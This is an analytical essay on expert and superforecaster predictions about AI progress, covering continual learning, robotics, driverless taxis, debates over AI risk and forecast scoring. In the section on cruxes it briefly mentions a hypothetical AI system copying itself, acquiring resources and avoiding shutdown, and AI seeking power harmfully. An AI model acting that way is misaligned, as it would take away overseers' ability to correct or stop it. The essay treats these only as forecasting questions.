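*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes a more detailed test, in which agents carry out a series of machine-learning research projects. It measures separately how past experience affects where an agent starts, how it explores and what it finally achieves. The distinction is useful because an agent's notes could give it a better start but then lead it to explore less, which is how a mistaken early belief would harm its results.

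Seven of the safety researchers in the small survey estimated the chance that AI agents capable of continual learning will be widespread within three years. Five put it below 50%, and the seven estimates spanned 70 percentage points. The organisers call the survey fairly low-effort, and seven people can't represent a field. One respondent argued that companies can't control what users will write, so a model that learned from every user might pick up behaviour that its maker never approved. If so, companies could leave out continual learning on purpose, and panelists in 2031 might call its absence a serious limitation even if engineers knew how to add it.

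These forecasts also depend on how LEAP divided the list. In October 2025, AI Frontiers published *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, which scored GPT-5 at 57% on a scale covering ten human abilities. GPT-5 got zero for long-term memory storage, which the article called the most uncertain remaining gap and the only one that needed a breakthrough. LEAP's experts also gave memory their lowest median, 20%. But the article treats long-term memory storage and continual learning as the same thing, whereas LEAP groups continual learning with metacognition, which had a median of 55%. Respondents could therefore have counted the same weakness in either category, depending on whether they pictured a system that forgets facts or one that fails to get better at its job.

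### Seven problems or one

Many low forecasters proposed a separate fix for each limitation, such as retrieval to reduce hallucination and larger stores to improve memory. High forecasters often replied that the limitations are "intrinsically interlinked" and that only "entirely new architectures" would overcome them. But the limitations could be linked without requiring a new architecture, if they share a cause that more training would remove. One low forecaster held a similar view, expecting more computing power, larger models and more data to improve reasoning, memory and embodiment alike.

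A shared cause doesn't have to mean slow progress, either. Suppose each of the seven weaknesses has a 60% chance of being solved by 2030. If they are independent, the chance that all seven are solved is

0.6⁷ ≈ 3%,

and the chance that none is solved is 0.4⁷, or about 0.2%. If one breakthrough would solve them all, those chances are 60% and 40%. Forecasters could give the same numbers for each limitation and still expect very different worlds.

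Collaboration between AI systems looks like the easiest limitation to treat separately. Low forecasters called it largely a matter of integration and common standards, which companies have strong commercial reasons to get right. The thousands of agents behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof show that AI systems can already coordinate on a large scale, but they were copies of one model working for one company. Some respondents worried about systems that represent companies with competing interests, where a common message format doesn't determine which system should give way. Murphy and colleagues list this worry among the low forecasters' reasons, although it supports a higher estimate.

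The ARC-AGI-3 result also suggests that these problems are separate, since better context management raised the score enormously without any change to the model. Other evidence suggests that they are linked. A model can stop guessing only if it can estimate how likely it is to be right, so hallucination depends partly on metacognition. Memory does too, because a system that never checks its beliefs will store its mistakes. A scale like the one in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* can't capture such links. It gives ten abilities equal weight, so perfect memory adds at most ten points, however much it might help with the other nine.

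An experiment could measure the link directly. Researchers could run the same model on the database questions in four ways: with or without stored notes, and with or without a person who points out each mistaken belief. The person stands in for the self-correction that the model lacks. Suppose the system scores 20 with neither kind of help and 25 with either one alone. If the two problems are separate, their effects should simply add up, and the score with both should be about 30. If it is 60, the extra is

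60 − 25 − 25 + 20 = 30 points,

which neither kind of help can produce alone. Low forecasters who expect to fix memory first and self-correction later would then be in trouble, because most of the benefit would arrive only with the second fix.

This would still leave the claim about architecture open. The best evidence for that claim would be several years in which larger models of the present kind improved on tests but still failed to correct mistaken beliefs, followed by a differently built system that improved on several limitations at once. If more training alone teaches models of the present kind to correct mistaken beliefs, the claim will be much harder to defend. Asawa and colleagues designed their benchmark so that others can add systems and tasks, which means researchers can start looking for this evidence before the panel votes in 2031.

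## The arguments over robots and the physical world

Of the seven limitations on LEAP's list, experts disagreed most about "limited embodiment", meaning trouble with inputs other than text and images (touch, for example) and with getting around the physical world. Experts forecast what share of the panel would call this a serious limitation, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from 30% to 75%. A tenth of the forecasts were below 20%, and a tenth were above 90%.

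Some of this spread probably comes from the wording. The item's label includes "robotics", but its definition covers only senses and navigation, not the use of hands, which most physical work requires. An expert who pictured a driverless taxi could reasonably forecast 20%, and one who pictured a robot plumber 90%.

The word "cognitive" is also a problem. Murphy and colleagues quote a roboticist who doubted that embodied AI would progress quickly because of sensors, communication delays and other practical problems, "regardless of how good the brain is". A panelist who agrees could attribute the limitation to the machinery and vote in 2031 that embodiment isn't a serious cognitive limitation.

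### A robot on wheels

Experts with low forecasts often pointed to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. One called its vehicles "basically a robot on wheels" and concluded that navigating the real world was a manageable problem. Waymo is good evidence for the question as LEAP worded it, because navigation is half of the definition and Waymo's cars carry paying passengers through city traffic without a driver.

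High forecasters mostly based their arguments on the shortage of training data. Language models could learn from text that people had already written, but there is no comparable record of physical actions, such as how hard a hand grips a wet glass. Developers have to collect this data, often by putting robots to work in real settings, but few customers want a robot that can't do its job until it has learned from that data. A roboticist on the panel called the field "severely data restricted". According to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026), the speed of progress will depend on high-quality training data and on how well developers combine large AI models with simulation and an understanding of the physical world.

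Cost alone shouldn't stop developers from collecting robot data on a large scale. For illustration, if an hour of data costs $50, including a person to guide the robot, ten million hours would cost $500 million, or about 0.4% of the $130 billion that private investors put into AI in 2024. Getting varied data is harder. Ten million hours in a hundred similar kitchens might teach a robot little about the next kitchen, and nobody knows how many hours would be enough. Simulation can supply variety cheaply, but only if simulated cloth, mud and cable behave like the real thing.

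Many high forecasters said farms and building sites would be especially difficult for robots. A warehouse operator can arrange the shelves to suit a robot, but a building site changes from day to day. LatestLY's *Next 5 Years Will Shape Robotics Future* (2026) reports on four scenarios for 2031 from the World Economic Forum, which considers two of them most likely. In one, robots spread steadily in controlled settings such as logistics, ports and mines. In the other, people become disillusioned with the technology.

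### Is driving good evidence about hands?

Driving is much weaker evidence about manipulation than about navigation. A car has only a few controls, traffic follows published rules, and a good driver avoids touching anything. A robot that cooks or lays pipes has to touch things constantly and coordinate many joints while objects bend, slip or break. Mayland made a related point in his interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, that machines can excel at things people find hard and be awful at things people find trivial, such as moving objects around. This is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec.

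Carmakers also had an easier way to collect data than makers of household robots. They could fit sensors to cars and record skilled drivers using the same kind of machine that would later drive itself, whereas few people do housework by operating robot arms.

In one respect, though, driving is harder. A mistake at speed can kill someone, while a robot that drops a sock can pick it up again. If a robot succeeds 90% of the time, notices its failures and has an independent second try, its success rate becomes

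1 − 0.1² = 99%.

A driverless car often can't try again after a mistake at a busy junction. Household robots could therefore become useful with much less reliable software than driverless cars need, at least for tasks where a failed attempt does little harm and can be repeated.

Both sides can also cite the history of driverless cars. One expert who expected slow progress noted that companies had spent more than 15 years and $100 billion on them and were still expanding their first services. If robot hands also took 15 years, counting from 2025, they would arrive in 2040, long after the panel's vote. That may be too pessimistic, because today's developers can start with models that recognise objects and follow spoken instructions.

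Company videos of robots folding laundry don't settle the matter. If a robot succeeds 30% of the time, a company that films ten attempts has a 97% chance of recording at least one success:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%.

A more convincing test would let outsiders choose the homes, the objects and the number of attempts, and would count every failure.

### How many taxis the forecasts need

LEAP's question about driverless taxis helps quantify some of these arguments. The Institute based its starting figure of 0.27% on about 36,000 daily Waymo trips out of an estimated 13.6 million daily ride-hailing trips in the US. One respondent put Waymo's fleet at 1,500 cars, or 24 trips per car per day. If that rate and the total number of trips stay the same, each group's median can be converted into a fleet size.

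| Group | Median for 2027 | Cars needed | Median for 2030 | Cars needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.3% | 41,000 | 20% | 113,000 |
| Public | 5% | 28,000 | 12% | 68,000 |
| Superforecasters | 2% | 11,000 | 8% | 45,000 |

The same respondent wrote that Waymo planned to have 3,500 cars by 2026. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2027 would require about three times as many cars, and the experts' median nearly twelve times as many. The experts' number looks much too high unless other companies supply most of those cars.

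Curiously, this respondent was a high forecaster. Growing from 1,500 to 3,500 cars is a 2.3-fold increase, and repeating it every year gives 8,200 cars at the end of 2027 and 104,000 at the end of 2030. Those fleets would provide 1.4% and 18% of trips. The first figure is below even the superforecasters' median, so the respondent's main reason for going higher was Tesla, which might deploy five times as many cars as Waymo. If it did, the share for 2027 would be

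1.4% × 6 = 8.4%,

which is close to the experts' median. The same assumption can't hold until 2030, because 18% × 6 is more than all the trips there are, unless cheap rides greatly enlarge the market.

Much of the disagreement about 2027 may therefore be about Tesla. Respondents put its output at about 2 million cars a year, so 41,000 cars would be 2% of a year's production. The obstacle is software, because the question counts only cars that drive themselves without human help, and in May 2025 Waymo was the only company offering such trips in the US. One low forecaster thought it "well under 25% likely" that all of Tesla's new cars would be able to work as taxis straight from the factory, but the experts' median requires only a small fraction of them to do so. Since the cars can share the same software, Tesla might be able to add tens of thousands quickly or hardly any. This could help explain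 why the median expert's range for 2027 was so wide, with a 25% quantile of 2.3% and a 75% quantile of 15%.

The rules are also unclear about whether the share "in" 2027, based on data up to 1 January 2028, means the share for the whole year or the latest rate. If trips double over the year, the rate at the end is about 1.4 times the year's average.

### Will the growth compound?

High forecasters expected a data flywheel, in which more trips produce more data, the data makes self-driving cars safer, and safer cars attract more passengers. They cited studies in which Waymo's cars had far fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, and they expected trust in the cars to grow as people got used to them.

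Low forecasters replied that Waymo has to adapt its system to each region, "down to individual intersections", so they expected it to grow by steady additions instead of multiplying. This makes an enormous difference. Another respondent said Waymo had grown about 8.5-fold in the year to March 2025. If that refers to trips, the company added about 220,000 a week over the year, reaching 250,000. If it kept adding the same number each year, its share of the 95 million weekly US trips at the end of 2030 would be

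(250,000 + 5.7 × 220,000) ÷ 95 million ≈ 1.6%.

Three quarters of the superforecasters gave 3% or more, so even most people in the more cautious group expect faster growth than this.

Winter weather is a better reason for doubt. Waymo began in cities with little or no snow, and low forecasters argued that success in Phoenix or Miami wouldn't carry over easily to Boston or Chicago. The cars need practice to drive safely on icy roads, but that practice is itself dangerous. If driverless taxis couldn't serve the places where half of US trips happen, they would need 40% of the trips everywhere else to reach a national share of 20%.

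Price could also slow the spread of self-driving cars. One low forecaster said Waymo's rides still cost 30% to 40% more than Uber's or Lyft's, while high forecasters expected the cars to become cheaper than human drivers. Others worried about unions and local rules that vary from place to place. Mayland compared AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because companies go "from city to city" dealing with regulations. He suspected other forecasters had assumed too close a link between progress in AI and the number of self-driving cars on the road.

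Many low forecasters pointed to earlier promises that had proved too optimistic. "At every point in the past this has seemed much closer than in actuality," one wrote. That record is a good reason to distrust announced dates for services that don't exist yet, such as Tesla's at the time of the survey. It is a weaker reason to doubt Waymo, whose cars were already carrying passengers.

Superforecasters seem to have given these obstacles more weight than experts did. If one expert and one superforecaster were picked at random, the expert's median for 2027 would be higher nearly three quarters of the time, ignoring ties. The gap between the two groups is usually much smaller. The superforecasters' caution about 2027 looks justified, because their median could be reached without a breakthrough from Tesla. The experts' forecast of 20% for 2030 is ambitious but doesn't depend on a new competitor,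 since it is only slightly above the 18% that Waymo's planned growth would produce.

Self-driving taxis that work only in certain areas could take 20% of the market while the technology still matched LEAP's slow scenario, because the moderate scenario requires cars that can drive anywhere.

### Capable robots still have to be built

A company can copy software almost instantly, but it has to manufacture every robot. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch by Denain and Rivière (2026), considers a scenario in which robots soon become able to do most manual tasks. Billions of people do physical work, so demand for robots would be nearly unlimited, and the capacity of factories and component suppliers would limit how fast production could grow.

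If factories built 100,000 such robots in the first year and doubled their output every year after that, they wouldn't complete the billionth until the fourteenth year. A forecaster could therefore expect an excellent robot by 2030 but little effect on the economy by then. This forecaster should expect panelists to vote "disagree" on LEAP's embodiment question, since a shortage of robots isn't a cognitive limitation.

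The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that technologies that reshaped the world economy, from sailing ships to shipping containers, each took more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use to do so. He applies this to both humanoid robots and language models. His examples are good evidence against a sudden transformation, but we can't use them to predict what a laboratory robot will be able to do in 2030.

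Cheap robots may come before reliable ones. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks…* asks whether such a robot, learning from video, will cost less than $20,000. The forecast from 112 participants was 74%. Some robots already cost less than that, so learning is the harder requirement. The 74% forecast is compatible with the later Metaculus forecast of 2032 for a reliable household robot, because a machine could learn many tasks from video and do most of them badly.

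Questions about a single chore can still be vague. A comment under *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* cites experts who estimated in 2020 and 2021 that machines could take over 47% of the time people spend washing dishes within ten years. The commenter found this confusing, and the estimate is ambiguous. It could mean that a machine does about half of every wash, or that it does the whole job in about half of all homes.

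### Rapid software and slow robots

A forecaster can expect rapid progress in software and slow progress in robotics without contradiction. A developer can test thousands of copies of a program at once, while robots operate in real time and wear out. One LEAP expert predicted rapid progress in most areas but only moderate progress in robotics. Another thought the moderate scenario was achievable "even today" but was less sure about the robots.

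Forecasts about jobs show a similar division. LEAP's experts generally expected no significant losses in blue-collar work by 2030, while a quarter expected white-collar jobs to fall by more than 4%. Many respondents thought the need for dexterity and the unpredictable surroundings would protect manual workers, and some expected data-centre construction to help as well.

The gap might later close quickly, because AI could help design better robots and simulations if it becomes very good at research. One respondent thought blue-collar jobs were safe only until "advanced post-AGI robotics" arrived. Someone who takes this view could forecast a large vote for the embodiment limitation in 2030 and still expect capable robots a few years later.

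A single label for the pace of progress hides all of this. Take five areas from LEAP's scenarios (freelance software, research, fiction, cars and household robots) and score slow progress as 0, moderate as 1 and rapid as 2. Someone who expects rapid progress in the first three and slow progress in cars and robots has an average of

(2 + 2 + 2 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 = 1.2.

The closest label is "moderate", the same as for someone who expects moderate progress in every area. If the first person came to expect moderate progress in cars and robots, the average would rise to 1.6 and the closest label would be "rapid", although their view of software hadn't changed. Panelists don't have to weight the areas equally, so two people could also watch the same events until 2030 and vote for different scenarios.

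The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem in its 2026 question about AGI by counting only non-physical work. It says it has also devoted a whole wave of LEAP to robotics. If experts' forecasts for robots turned out to be only weakly related to their forecasts for FrontierMath, reporting separate rates of progress for software and robots would make more sense than asking for a single judgment about AI.

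## What discussion, new evidence and scoring do to the disagreement

LEAP's respondents write their reasons separately, so someone who expects robot hands to improve slowly doesn't have to answer someone who expects a breakthrough. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people with opposing views had to respond to each other's arguments. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, spent four months in 2022 forecasting threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

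The participants worked in teams and went through four stages of deliberation. Each team wrote up its members' main arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This was meant to avoid rewarding eloquent but misleading arguments.

The AI experts gave a much higher probability than the superforecasters did that AI would cause human extinction this century. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither group persuaded the other much. Yet the two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

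The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that the discussion had been too superficial. Many participants were probably new to the arguments about extinction, and they had a dozen other questions to discuss in the same few months.

### Eleven against eleven

The Forecasting Research Institute followed up in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, recruited through staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider Effective Altruism community.

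Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, talked online and by video, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31 hours. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity wouldn't recover for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
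|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 points, but discussion wasn't the only cause. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. People chosen for their extreme views also tend to give milder answers the second time, even if no one argues with them. A third group that forecast again after eight weeks without discussion would have shown how large this effect was.

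Scott Alexander's explanation doesn't fit these results well, because the participants had plenty of time and each group could summarise the other's arguments accurately. Rosenberg and colleagues think the disagreement goes deeper than the arguments about AI. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from cases in which a more intelligent species had wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with many large mammals. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. LEAP's respondents disagree in a similar way about which past cases to compare AI with, which can't be settled by checking a fact.

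Discussion may have other benefits. According to Harford, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟* (2026), a newspaper column published in Arabic, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and two colleagues found that taking part in forecasting tournaments reduces political polarisation. This is compatible with the collaboration's results, because people can understand their opponents better without changing their own forecasts.

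The collaboration was about risk, so it is only indirect evidence about disagreements over milestones. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains of cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But they disagreed about how soon after that AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median forecast was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. Their forecasts for a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics.

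### Why near-term results settle so little

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Most had to be answerable by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. For the median pair of one concerned participant and one sceptic, learning the answer would reduce the gap by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 to about 21.5 points.

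An invented example helps explain why the number is so small. Suppose a concerned person thinks there is a 60% chance that METR will find these abilities. They would put the risk of catastrophe at 30% if it does and 17.5% if it doesn't, which makes 25% overall. A sceptic gives the finding a 20% chance and would put the risk at 3% or 0.5%, which makes 1% overall. The gap is 24 points now. It would be 27 points after a positive finding and 17 points after a negative one. Using a probability halfway between their two forecasts, the average gap afterwards is

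0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 17 = 21 points.

Their gap narrows by three points on average only because they disagree about what METR will find. If both had given that finding a 40% chance, with all else equal, they would have started at 22.5% and 1.5%, and the gap of 21 points would have stayed the same on average after the answer. So people who agree about what will happen in the next few years can't expect those events to bring their views closer together, and the tournament's two groups often did agree about them.

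A question can still matter a great deal to one person. For at least half of each group, Rosenberg and colleagues found a question at least 5% to 10% as informative as being told whether AI would in fact cause a catastrophe. For example, suppose a concerned person puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks the answer to a question is 20% likely to be yes. A question this informative would lower their forecast to 6.2% if the answer were yes and raise it to 29.7% if it were no.

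The two groups mostly cared about different questions. Concerned participants found questions about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, most informative. Sceptics cared more about whether AI would help develop lethal technologies and whether a real system would try to gain power in a harmful way. Most of LEAP's questions are about progress in many AI capabilities and near-term economic effects, which didn't look like strong cruxes for either group.

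Participants also said they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. This is reasonable if those peers have noticed something new, but everyone can end up waiting for someone else to change first. The journal version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), has a subtitle about "the limits of adversarial collaboration", which seems a fair description of the result.

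### What nine months of news changed

LEAP tests the effect of new evidence without organised debate. It asked twice about AI's effect on society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these averages for people who answered both times.

| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
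| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. The largest share of superforecasters considered "technology of the decade" the most likely outcome in 2025 (38%) and "technology of the century" the most likely in 2026 (43%). The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

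These are averages, and most individuals barely moved. Over the nine months, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. So nearly as many people made a large move down as up after seeing the same AI news. Some of this movement may be noise, since it is hard to remember what one meant by an answer of 7.5 last summer. The Institute could measure the noise by asking a few people the same question twice in one month.

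The superforecasters moved towards the experts, but this doesn't show that news reduces disagreement more than debate does. The question was much broader than the one about extinction, and the two groups started much closer together. The Institute had also published LEAP's first results in November 2025, so superforecasters could have seen that experts expected more from AI than they did. Some may have moved in response to those results rather than to anything AI had done.

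De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) gives a clearer example of evidence changing someone's mind. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, partly because the models didn't seem good at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. Then they solved important open problems in mathematics, and he dropped that argument. By August 2026 he thought AI forecasters were close to human performance. He works with a company that builds them, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he had given a reason that events could refute.

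Researchers can ask people in advance how a result would affect their forecasts. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Institute in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI research would accelerate, and how society would change, given several hypothetical pieces of evidence. If two people give different forecasts after assuming the same evidence, they disagree about what the evidence means, and more evidence may not resolve their disagreement.

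LEAP now does something similar with its scenarios. In its ninth wave (May and June 2026), panelists forecast the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median expert's answers.

| By | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
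| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert therefore thinks the pace of progress matters a lot for risk. This seems to conflict with the adversarial collaboration, where capabilities weren't strong cruxes. One difference is that LEAP's rapid scenario describes AI that can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, which is a much bigger advance than a high benchmark score. A result can also change everyone's forecast without narrowing the gap between them. If rapid progress moved a sceptic from 0.1% to 0.5% and a concerned person from 10% to 50%, both forecasts would rise fivefold, but the gap would grow from 9.9 to 49.5 percentage points.

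The Institute's posts on the ninth wave and the tenth (*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*) report no further repeated questions. One repeated question can't show whether the experts as a whole are moving towards agreement. Repeating the scenario question would be more useful, especially with its wording corrected.

### How scoring works

According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Tetlock became interested in scoring forecasts after noticing in the 1980s that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. He collected forecasts that he could check and waited to see how they turned out. His 2005 book became famous for finding that the experts' forecasts were about as accurate as random guessing.

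The usual score for a probability is the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who forecasts 70% scores

(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens

(0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that people get their best (lowest) expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects to score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they exaggerate and say 90%, they expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. If they play safe and say 50%, they also expect 0.25.

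Quantile forecasts need a different scoring rule. A common one penalizes a miss in proportion to its size, at a rate that depends on its direction. For a 25% quantile, the penalty is 0.25 for each unit the outcome is above the forecast and 0.75 for each unit it is below. The expected penalty is lowest when the forecast is the value that the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. For a 50% quantile, the rate is the same in both directions.

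Proper scoring rules don't guarantee honest forecasts when only the best few scores win a prize. An honest forecast near the middle of the group will rarely win, so someone who wants the prize may do better with a bold guess. This could be a problem for LEAP, which has prizes for accuracy, though panelists who care mainly about their reputation or the research have less reason to gamble.

Scoring also needs many questions. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, one person says 70% and another says 60%. The first is the better forecaster, but only by 0.01 on average. On a single question, the first person wins by 0.07 if the event happens and loses by 0.13 if it doesn't. This difference has a standard deviation of about 0.092, so for the average advantage to be twice its standard error, one needs

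(2 × 0.092 ÷ 0.01)² ≈ 340 independent questions.

### Forecasts against outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the persuasion tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group gave in 2022 to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| AI result by 2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
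| Score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, and superforecasters did so by more. The olympiad result was the biggest surprise. Experts gave it nearly four times the probability that superforecasters did, but the Brier score hardly rewards them for it, because both forecasts were far too low:

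superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84.

On climate technology, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

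Superforecasters expected slower change than experts did in both climate and AI, and they were more accurate on the climate questions but less accurate on the AI ones. Forecasters who tend to expect slow change score better on subjects where change is slow, so the overall ranking depends on which subjects the organisers asked about. That may help explain why the two groups were almost equally accurate overall. Across the 38 questions, the tournament's most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant.

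No LEAP results on this scale seem to be public yet, but events have already tested a few of its forecasts.

| LEAP forecast | Superforecasters | Experts | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems in 2026 | – | 14% | At least 33% |
| Longest METR time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |
| Year in which AI beats the superforecaster benchmark on ForecastBench | 2028 | 2030 | 68.8 points for the best AI against 68.9 in autumn 2026 |

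The LiveCodeBench forecast was clearly too low. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one problem set. Later sets may be harder, but the Forecasting Research Institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more regardless. Superforecasters disagreed widely with each other, and a quarter of them forecast at least 60% for 2030.

The time-horizon forecast is a milder case. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, so the experts' median implied a little over one doubling in eight months, or a doubling time of about seven months. The record then doubled before the survey closed. METR's results arrive in jumps, so one model can't establish a growth rate, but this one brought the record to only 18 minutes below the experts' year-end median. It had already passed the public's median of 3 hours. The survey stayed open for three more days, so a few panelists may have seen the result before answering.

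The superforecasters expected faster progress on ForecastBench than any other group did, but they may still have been too cautious. According to de Neufville, the Institute announced in July 2026 that the best AI forecasters were statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on the benchmark. Harford's column reports the point scores, including 62.8 for ordinary people. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November, describes AI forecasters as equal to or better than the best humans on this kind of question.

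Other LEAP forecasts with early dates are harder to grade. Experts forecast that AI would assist 4% of US work hours in 2025, according to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction market based on a LEAP question. They hadn't seen the revised starting figure of 4.1%, which was already slightly above their forecast. If the final figure for 2025 is 6%, that revision will explain some of their miss. AI has probably reached levels on FrontierMath that the median expert expected years later, as it has with the Millennium Prize Problems, but the experts made their FrontierMath forecasts before the test was corrected.

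A good prediction can also count as a miss under the rules. In the ninth wave, the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that this didn't count, because the models had already been released. That decision follows the rules, but panelists who expected governments to intervene soon could reasonably feel they had been right.

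LEAP has no clear overestimate to set against these results so far, though its driverless-taxi forecasts for 2027 look high and haven't resolved. This is partly because a record can beat a forecast on any day before the deadline, while nobody can call a forecast too high until the deadline has passed. The first results will therefore tend to make the panel look too cautious, even if its forecasts turn out to be too high as often as too low.

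Public predictions by well-known people show more overestimates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, had graded five such predictions by September 2026, and only the one about an olympiad gold medal had come true. The four misses were predictions that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions chosen because they were prominent can't represent the faster-progress side. Still, it is suggestive that the one success was on a test with fixed marking, while at least three of the misses were about work.

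### Does accuracy about 2025 carry over to 2040?

On the tournament's AI questions, the experts did better than the superforecasters. How much should that count? Treat each group's probabilities as the forecasts of one person, and compare how likely each considered the four results. If the results are independent, one multiplies the ratios:

(21.4 ÷ 9.3) × (25 ÷ 7.2) × (43.5 ÷ 20.1) × (8.6 ÷ 2.3) ≈ 65.

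On this calculation, someone who began with equal trust in the two groups would end up trusting the experts 65 to 1. But the four results weren't independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and this raised all four scores. If the results amount to a single surprise, the ratio is between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. That is a reason to lean towards the experts on AI benchmarks, but a weak reason to defer to them about AI in general.

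Averaging forecasts helps less when nearly everyone errs in the same direction, as they did on AI. The median of the tournament's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's because people's separate errors partly cancelled out, but shared errors don't cancel. Individual forecasters also did no better than two very simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly.

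The most direct evidence comes from the Institute's comparison of participants' short-run accuracy with their forecasts for long-term risks. The correlations were close to zero, and none was significant. Accurate forecasters were no more likely than inaccurate ones to think AI or anything else would cause a catastrophe by 2100.

This result shouldn't be stretched too far. With 169 people, a correlation has to be about 0.15 to be significant. Luck also plays a large part in scores from 38 questions, and luck dilutes correlations. Suppose it accounts for 70% of the variation in scores. Then a true correlation of 0.25 between skill and some belief would show up as only

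0.25 × √0.3 ≈ 0.14.

So the tournament's results rule out a strong link, but they could easily have missed a moderate one. The tournament tested beliefs about risk, and nobody has yet published the same test for beliefs about milestones. A link seems more likely there, because someone who understands why MATH scores rose so fast may know something useful about later capabilities.

Superforecasters' reputations are based on much shorter forecasts than LEAP's. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. But the period from summer 2025 to the end of 2040 is about 5,600 days, almost 19 times as long as 300 days, and the study doesn't show how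 much of their advantage remains over that long a period.

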